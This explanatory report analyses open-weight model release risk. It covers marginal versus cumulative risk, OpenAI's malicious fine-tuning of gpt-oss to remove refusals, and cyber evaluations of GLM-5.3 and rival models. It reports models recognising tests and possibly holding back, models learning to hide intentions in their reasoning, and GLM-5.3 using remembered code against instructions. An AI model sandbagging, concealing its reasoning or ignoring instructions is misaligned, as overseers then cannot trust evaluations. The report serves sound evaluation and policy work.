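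*Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) examines how competition affects the value of waiting when firms make investments they can't undo. In its model, if firms can react to each other and each invests as soon as the price reaches a fixed level, the threat of being overtaken drives the value of waiting to zero. Waiting still has value if firms commit to their plans in advance, and in some cases even if they don't. These firms care only about their own profits, so the theory may help explain why developers rush, but it doesn't show that rushing is good for anyone else.

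### The argument over equivalent models

Those who favour release say that withholding a model achieves very little if attackers will soon have an equivalent one, because the public loses several months of benefits while a determined attacker only has to wait. Tse and colleagues, who wrote partly for an open-weight developer, partly agree, saying that a model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces cheap and available capabilities. Özcan and colleagues write that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

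Some companies have written this reasoning into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that certain safety frameworks let a company reduce its protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

Critics reply that every developer can make the same argument. In the worked example, a developer that publishes now counts only four months of expected harm, which is 5.6 out of a total of 50. Its rival counts none, because an equal model is already public when it publishes. Neither developer takes responsibility for the remaining 44.4. The same accounting also leaves out most of the benefits, but no one needs to be held responsible for those.

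The forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers with laboratories that do dangerous research on viruses. Its example is a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11 per cent over a year, however many other laboratories are equally careless. A commenter suggests that with three to ten leading developers, each one's share should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The reply gives the example of three developers who each have an independent 80 per cent chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2 per cent and removing one developer only lowers it to 96 per cent, so each could truthfully say that it added 3.2 percentage points.

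Both sides can have their arithmetic right because they are answering different questions. A developer deciding alone needs to know what its own release would change, whereas a government or a group of developers can influence several releases and needs to know their total effect. Even a single developer may have more influence than the rival case assumes, because it can warn the rival if its test reveals a danger that the rival's model shares. In the example, persuading the rival to hold back in those cases would be worth about 33. Even a one-in-ten chance of success would add 3.3 to the value of waiting, which was 1.3 before. But announcing an intention to wait could encourage the rival to publish sooner.

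### How small increases add up

A rule that permits any release with a small marginal risk does not limit the total risk. If each release raises the risk of some harm by 3 per cent of its current level, an assessor who compares each model with the one before will report a 3 per cent increase every time. The total increase, however, will be 34 per cent after ten releases (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34) and 81 per cent after twenty.

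The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring what each release adds. If the limit were 20 per cent above the starting level, for instance, the seventh release in the example would be the first to exceed it.

A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would reveal accumulated risk. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify whether they use a fixed baseline or the most risk-enabling models already available. GovAI lists other possible baselines, including human performance and the company's own previous model, and notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. This may help explain why companies rely on marginal risk, but someone still has to track total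 risk.

Total risk does not have to rise. The 2025 report notes that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. If one release raised risk by 3 per cent and defenders then reduced it by 3 per cent before the next, it would end slightly below where it began. Several similar models released in the same month may also add little more risk than one of them would, because an attacker needs only the best. The 3 per cent increase is an assumption, and real increases may be uneven, with nine negligible releases followed by one that gives attackers something they lacked. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and decide whether it warrants a different release threshold.

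### The cost of waiting too long

Withholding a model is reversible, but it can cause permanent harm. If criminals attack a hospital through a flaw that its security team would have found with the model, publishing the model next year won't undo the attack. Researchers can also lose time, and a safety problem that they could have found in this generation of models may pass into the next. In the worked example, users of a safe model permanently lose 5 out of 60 because of the three-month test.

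Climate change is a useful comparison because delay itself does irreversible damage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a simple model in which a government can cut emissions now or wait until it knows more about the climate. Fast learning strengthens the case for waiting. But emissions stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and if the resulting harm is large enough, acting now is better. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to act early, so an assessor has to ask what each choice would make permanent. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

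A developer may also undercount the benefits of release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open-weight models public goods because they let many people work on AI and its safety. The company has an interest in that description because it develops such models, but the economic point is sound. Much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, so a calculation based on the developer's own revenue would leave it out, along with the harm to victims of misuse, who are also mostly outsiders.

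The 2025 forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes an unusually explicit attempt to weigh both errors for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author guesses that releasing such models would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than having only well-protected closed models at that level, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Most of the estimate comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author puts at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. At the author's figure of 30 million deaths for COVID-19, a 0.1 per cent chance gives only 30,000 deaths a year, so the higher estimate requires a greater probability or deadlier pandemics.

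Even so, the author thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights help outside researchers work on controlling much more powerful AI and make the public more aware of what is coming. That judgement depends on the author's estimate of a roughly 30 per cent chance that AI systems eventually take over. Leaving aside the effect on later dangers, the author considers release at this level harmful, and declines to campaign for it in any case. The author also expects open weights to matter less for safety if AI companies give researchers better access to closed models. A developer that decides to wait can therefore reduce the downside of waiting by giving safety researchers and defenders access to the model in the meantime.

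## Estimating what a modified model could do

Before release, a developer has to estimate what other people could make from its model, and tests of the model as shipped are a poor guide. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a test with long questions about creating a biological threat. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about 0 per cent because it refused to answer, while the estimate for human experts was about 20 per cent. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy outscored the experts.

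A low score for the shipped model therefore gives only a lower bound on what the weights can do. Tse and colleagues recommend that evaluators alter the model themselves, as an attacker would, and say that this gives a tighter upper bound. This slightly overstates what the test shows, because if an alteration fails to make a model dangerous, someone with better data or newer software may still succeed. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety and capability report on the models, warns that even the cyber scores of its specially trained version are probably lower bounds.

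### Getting the most out of a model

Evaluators call this work elicitation, and they usually combine several methods:

- Running a helpful-only variant. Evaluators train a copy to comply with every request, so that refusals no longer hide what it knows.
- Adding tools and agent software. A browser lets the model look things up, and a terminal lets it run commands. Agent software, often called a scaffold, passes the results back to the model and keeps it working through a long task.
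- Training for the dangerous domain. Evaluators carry out malicious fine-tuning with tasks from the field of concern.
- Allowing many attempts. A criminal whose attack fails can ask the model for another, so evaluators often count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

The number of attempts can greatly change a model's score. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, it has a 46 per cent chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts (1 − 0.95¹²). In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α is 1 for independent attempts and lower when they resemble each other. With an α of 0.5, twelve attempts are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, and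 the chance of at least one success falls from 46 to 16 per cent.

Extra attempts also help only people who can recognise a success. A hacker can see whether a program has broken into its target, but a novice with twelve versions of a laboratory procedure may have no way to tell which one is right.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The study by Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, is the main public example of malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI published it in August 2025 with the two gpt-oss models, and it covers the larger one.

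The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They used the same software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without lowering scores on a general science test. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They did not train one for a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up its own development, because gpt-oss's abilities there were far from worrying.

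Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High danger level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. OpenAI had judged that o3, one of its closed models, was below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their main comparison. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper estimate of what attackers could get from the public version by tricking it.

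#### Biology

The biology training combined web browsing with public and in-house questions about biology and chemistry. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team added training on that task. They compared the resulting model with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
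|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
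| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in procedures that are not online | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline on the first test and below it on the two tests of laboratory procedures. Its one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge conflicts with the 1.2-point deficit that Zhang reports. The model card also shows o3 ahead, but it used the released version of gpt-oss, while the study used a slightly earlier one. Either way, the two models scored about the same.

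SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. But the model card reports that SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall. Asking the model the same question repeatedly and taking its most common answer did not raise its biology scores.

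#### Cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text, and gave it a terminal and a browser. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, where the training produced a slight gain within the margin of error. In the model card, the trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3, with a challenge counted as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded.

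The team also used five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack. Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints.

Neither training gpt-oss on another model's successful solutions nor having it choose the best of several possible next steps ever gained more than four points. Wallace and colleagues used the formula above to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. They thought a well-funded group searching open-source code on its own machines might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

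Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model gave up too soon, misjudged how long its tools could run and ignored hints. It didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4 per cent. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that cyber training made little difference, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in general agent skills. But the same failures are a reason to expect improvement, since better agent software can manage time limits and tell a model to keep trying.

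#### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model, though they did not aim to determine its overall risk level. They concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability that open-weight models already offered, without substantially advancing it.

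That second conclusion became easier to reach while the work was under way. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and on most of the biology tests at least one open-weight model now scored close to the unmodified gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished before those releases, the same model would have looked like a larger advance over existing open-weight models.

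The comparison was also biased in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning on the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This makes the small marginal risk they found more believable.

The finding that gpt-oss was below High is harder for an outsider to check, because it relies on OpenAI's judgement of o3 and OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model at High. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had already passed the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. It had not passed the baseline on ProtocolQA, so the finding depended heavily on that test. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. OpenAI later said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did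 not share them.

The study also could not show how much the model would help a person. It did not measure what novices could do with the model, and most of its tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack. A model could do well on these tests but be little use in a laboratory, or it could help in ways the tests did not measure.

#### What has changed since August 2025

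These results are for a 2025 model, and o3 is no longer a useful upper bound. According to Zhang, DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, scored higher on many well-known reasoning tests than OpenAI's GPT-5, which is newer than o3. The leading open-weight model is now only about two months behind the best closed models.

OpenAI was already treating one closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that held for biology, open-weight models would have caught up with ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026. This is only an extrapolation from general abilities, and a developer would have to test it. The scores of zero in the simulated networks became outdated even faster, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging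 Face's real servers in July 2026. A developer can copy the gpt-oss study's method, but can't cite its scores as evidence about a current model.

### Choices that can make a model look safer than it is

An evaluator has to decide whom to imitate, how much computing power to use, what data to train on and when to stop.

An evaluator who modifies a model only as a hobbyist could will miss what a professional team could publish for hobbyists to use. The gpt-oss study avoided this by assuming an attacker with a large budget, and in some respects OpenAI was better equipped than that attacker, since few criminals have OpenAI's training software or its private biology data. But METR points out that the study left out the case in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own legitimate work and publishes the result, which others could then build on. Such a company might have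 more money and expertise than the attacker in the study.

Computing power matters during the test as well as in training. A model that needs six hours for a task will fail if the evaluator stops it after one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used basic agent software. Earlier work had found that more elaborate software can improve results by keeping track of progress and handing parts of a task to other agents.

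Training data for dangerous skills is hard to obtain because experts have to write or select it. The cyber data for gpt-oss covered code-breaking well but contained no real examples of flaws unknown to a program's maker. The biology dataset was also fairly small. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of the original training data, and Wallace and colleagues say that putting it back might improve the model further. Their only evidence on this was mildly reassuring. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and the two did about equally well in biology.

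Evaluators can easily stop training too early. Suppose a danger test has a threshold of 54 and the evaluator measures the model after each quarter of a training run. The model scores 30, 38, 44 and 48.5, so the evaluator reports that it stayed below the threshold. The gains were 8, 6 and 4.5, each three-quarters of the one before. If that pattern continued, the model would pass 54 after half as much training again and level off at about 62. An attacker who could pay for the extra training would have no reason to stop where the evaluator did.

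*A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, assumes that the attacker controls the training data, goal, settings and length. On that assumption, a result after a fixed number of training steps describes only one of the attacker's many options. The paper measures harmful loss, the model's average error in predicting answers that fulfil harmful requests, separately from capability loss, its average error on ordinary tasks. An attacker wants both to be low, because a model that complies but can't write coherently is useless. An evaluator needs both measurements because, if a fine-tuned model scores badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, the training may have damaged it, and a more careful attacker could do better.

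### Models that recognise a test

Tse and colleagues warn that leading models recognise some tests and exploit loopholes in them. A model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test will look less capable than it is, while one that finds the answers online will look more capable.

Evaluators can do a lot to prevent and detect cheating. For the cyber tests, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions and pages that mentioned the hidden text, and saw no cheating through the browser. For several of the biology tests, OpenAI used an automated check to flag suspicious runs, then reviewed each one by hand.

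Hidden ability is harder to detect. Evaluators can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for remarks about being tested. OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on this reasoning when it trained gpt-oss, because earlier research found that models can learn to hide their intentions if training penalises them for expressing bad ones. Reasoning that never mentions a test is still weak evidence, since a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

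Malicious fine-tuning is a partial check on whether a model is holding back during testing. Training that rewards correct answers should make the model hold back less, because holding back lowers its reward. This works only if the model sometimes answers correctly, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A large jump in the score after a little training on harmless examples would suggest that the model already had the ability.

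### Why outside auditors need the weights

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model before its release has less access than any attacker will have afterwards. Tse and colleagues therefore say that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and to the model's internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. With that access, auditors can fine-tune the model themselves, continue a run the developer ended early and try data the developer didn't have.

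Giving auditors a model's weights usually creates a risk of theft. This risk matters less if the developer plans to publish the weights anyway, but it still matters because the audit may show that they should stay private. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's own computers.

Outside scrutiny of gpt-oss fell short of this. SecureBio evaluated a fine-tuned version, but METR reviewed only the method. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the study, a description of the training data and records of tests on a fine-tuned o4-mini. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although it removed one reference to a confidential draft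 at OpenAI's request.

The review still improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Across all its outside reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. In response, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test whose answers were not online, and it separated refusals from other failures. It declined to rerun every test with stronger agent software because it expected little gain. A reviewer with full access could have checked whether that was true.

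OpenAI did not publish the fine-tuned weights, and it described its training only in outline to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable, but readers have to take much of the study on trust. Once gpt-oss was public, anyone with enough computing power could run a similar experiment, but by then OpenAI could not undo the release.

### Signs of a weak study

Some warning signs are visible even to a reader who has no access to the model:

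- The evaluators report one training run. Results vary with chance and with the training settings, and an attacker can keep the best of several runs. If scores typically vary by 3 points from run to run (one standard deviation), the best of five will be about 3.5 points above the average. Error margins calculated from a single trained model's answers leave this out. The gpt-oss study gives such margins but no measure of how much its results would differ between repeated runs.
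- No experts supplied or checked the training data. A model that practised only on textbook questions may remain poor at practical work, and the study will then underestimate what a trained specialist could teach it.
- Scores were still rising when training ended, or the evaluators show only the final score. A reader needs the scores over the whole run, and the reason for stopping.
- There is no closed-weight comparison. If a stronger model also does badly under the same conditions, the test or the agent software may be at fault. The simulated networks in the gpt-oss study are an example, because a test on which every model scores zero can't show which one is more dangerous.
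- The evaluators don't explain the failures. Refusals, broken tools, expired time limits and wrong answers all lower a score, but only wrong answers suggest that the model lacks the skill, and even those may disappear with more training.
- The danger threshold is missing, or the developer set it after seeing the results.

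## Testing for cyber misuse

Cyber tests range from short puzzles to trials in which specialists direct a model against software that millions of people use. More realistic tests cost more and cover fewer cases, so an assessor needs several kinds. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced in August 2026, is a useful example because by the end of October its developer, a US government centre, a competitor and two outside groups had tested it.

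Most of the tests involve vulnerabilities and exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program, such as a mistake in how a browser handles memory. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Someone who finds a vulnerability may not be able to exploit it, since many flaws only crash the program.

### Short security puzzles

The easiest tests to run are capture-the-flag challenges like those OpenAI used for gpt-oss. A program can check the answers, so evaluators can run hundreds of challenges many times. Models have improved at them quickly. OpenAI's score rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Once the best models solve nearly every challenge in a set, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which of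 them is more dangerous.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks, including 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience and 8 for experts with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, Z.AI's previous model, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. This finding is least certain at the expert level, where each task accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score.

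A security puzzle has a known solution, so the solver can be sure there is a flaw to find, while real attackers have to decide where to look and often find nothing. Puzzles are also a weak test of whether a model can sustain a long attack.

### Finding flaws in real code

CyberGym uses known flaws in real programs. In its main task, a model receives a description of a flaw and the program's code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Z.AI reported a score of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.AI had trained the model on cyber tasks, so training on similar tasks may explain part of its lead. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding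 tests.

*GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the technology company noze, warns against treating a CyberGym score as a measure of the ability to discover new flaws. It cites the CyberGym paper, in which manual checking confirmed only 9 of 759 model-produced crashes as zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers. Someone has to sort through about 84 crashes for each zero-day found.

Z.AI also used its models to search for previously unknown flaws, and says they found 2,436 in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media reports that 1,097 were of medium to high severity, but Axios reports that more than 1,000 were critical or high. The difference matters because a medium-severity flaw may be of little use to an attacker. The total is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the flaws the software's maintainers had confirmed.

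A model's memory of open-source code can inflate its score on tests of its ability to find software flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that evaluators had planted in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can look for the lines that differ, but this would not reveal most real flaws, because they are in the original too.

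Memory doesn't explain all of those successes, since in some runs it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. But evaluators can't stop a model from relying on memory by cutting off its internet access. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly output it anyway and got the right answers. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of a model's runs as well as count its successes.

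### Building exploits

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how far a model can exploit a known software flaw. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and awards credit for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

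The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI switched off the US models' outer filters, so the scores measure what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Exploit milestones reached |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |
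| Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 solved 60 per cent as many puzzles as Anthropic's Mythos Preview but reached only 37 per cent as many exploit milestones. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on the puzzles but much worse on exploits. An assessor who saw only the puzzle scores would have underestimated Mythos Preview's lead over both models on exploits.

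Milestone scores can also hide whether a model ever completes the task. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached 32 per cent of the milestones but never ran code of its choice. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Anthropic ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and counted complete exploits for *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published on 29 September 2026. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic has mixed incentives. Reporting a strong score for GLM-5.3 supports its argument for controlling access to such models, but also means conceding that a free competitor comes close to one of its own.

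### Reading 50 successes in 410 attempts

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7 per cent, a difference that is not statistically significant. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 points, so the results would be consistent with anything from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. A 6-point lead would mean that Mythos Preview succeeded about 50 per cent more often, so the results don't show that the models are equal. Anthropic would have needed about 8,000 attempts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 1.5 points.

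If each attempt has a 12.2 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 73 per cent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.878¹⁰). But attempts at the same flaw are rarely independent, and the formula that Wallace and colleagues used for gpt-oss gives 34 per cent if α is 0.5.

The 50 successes could also have been spread across the flaws in very different ways. GLM-5.3 probably made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, since there were 410 attempts in total. If every flaw were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, it would have succeeded at least once on about 30 of them. If it always succeeded on some flaws and always failed on the others, it would have succeeded on five, and repeated attempts would not have helped. Evaluators should therefore report how many flaws a model succeeded on at least once.

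Anthropic also ran its own benchmark, Binary Exploitation, on which GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had no successes. With so few successes, the difference could be due to chance. If two equally capable models had four successes between them, one model would have all four about 12 per cent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation here because GLM-5.3 beat two earlier models.

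Scores from different evaluators are hard to combine. In the joint British and American tests, the strongest US models ran code of their choice on 49 per cent of the ExploitBench flaws, while Anthropic recorded a 13.7 per cent success rate for Mythos Preview. The evaluators may have tested different models, allowed different amounts of work or defined success differently. Even the same model, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint one.

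### Simulated network attacks

A cyber range is a practice network in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models in UK AISI and CAISI's earlier tests completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

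The average number of steps completed can be misleading because the steps come in sequence. A model that gets stuck at step 11 is never tested on the later steps, and a person who helped it past that step might get much further. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they were poor at sustaining a long task. It also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

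The range is also easier than a well-defended network because no defenders respond to the attack, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers have made sure that a route to the target exists. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

Open-weight models also cost less to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek, though this helps only if some succeed.

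Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios, each requiring a multi-stage attack based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but these were not identical to the ones given to GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

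### Expert trials on current software

Evaluators can also test whether a model can break into current software. Specialists run these tests on isolated machines and report new flaws to the software's makers.

In one of Anthropic's trials, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. It did this in a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another trial, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two flaws, one of them in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model built an exploit from them in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

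The $20.40 covers only the computing for a successful trial. To estimate what an attacker would spend, an assessor would also need to know how many trials failed. The researcher's skill matters too, because an expert may achieve more in 20 minutes than a novice could in a week.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to imitate a less sophisticated attacker in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The study concerns the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox, so an attacker can learn about a flaw from its fix before users receive the update.

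GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to attack each version of Firefox, using only information available when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. In each case it created a web page that could copy a file from a visitor's computer. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

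Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. This included preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. An attacker who obtained a finished setup from someone else would pay only the $1,000 per attack. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so attacking every version for a year would cost about $52,000 if the method kept working. The method may stop working, because the attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

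Similar attacks on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had better early scores on this kind of work and whose weights were then due in early November. The failure also shows that a benchmark can leave out much of what a real attack requires. GLM-5.3 could exploit Chrome's JavaScript engine in ExploitBench, but it was given the engine on its own, with the flaw already identified. An attacker also has to get through the browser's other protections.

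### Why estimates of the lag differ

Defenders can use the capability lag to estimate how long they have before a skill that exists in closed models becomes available for anyone to download. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It estimated a lag of about four months, which is shorter than Epoch's estimate.

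| Estimate from | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short puzzles | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI, as Kumari reports | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

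The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on puzzles but by nearly seven months on long attacks. AISI considers the longer figure less reliable because it has fewer cyber ranges, which test long attacks, than puzzles.

CAISI combines its tests using a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A model that scores 400 points higher on the resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so a 50 per cent chance would become 91 per cent. This allows CAISI to compare models tested on different tasks, but the result still depends on which tasks CAISI includes.

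Converting a score into months is also difficult because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in February, its successor scored 70 in April, and an open-weight model scores 60 in August. The open-weight model is six months behind the last closed model it beats, four months behind the first one that beats it, and five months behind on a straight line between the two. This matters for GLM-5.3 because AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Four months before GLM-5.3's release was April, and six or seven months before was February or January. A modest difference in the scores could have put the two estimates on opposite sides of the jump.

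GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview on one test, ExploitBench, but trails it by half a year on an index of many tests. The headline of Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) fits the ExploitBench result but overstates the model's general hacking ability.

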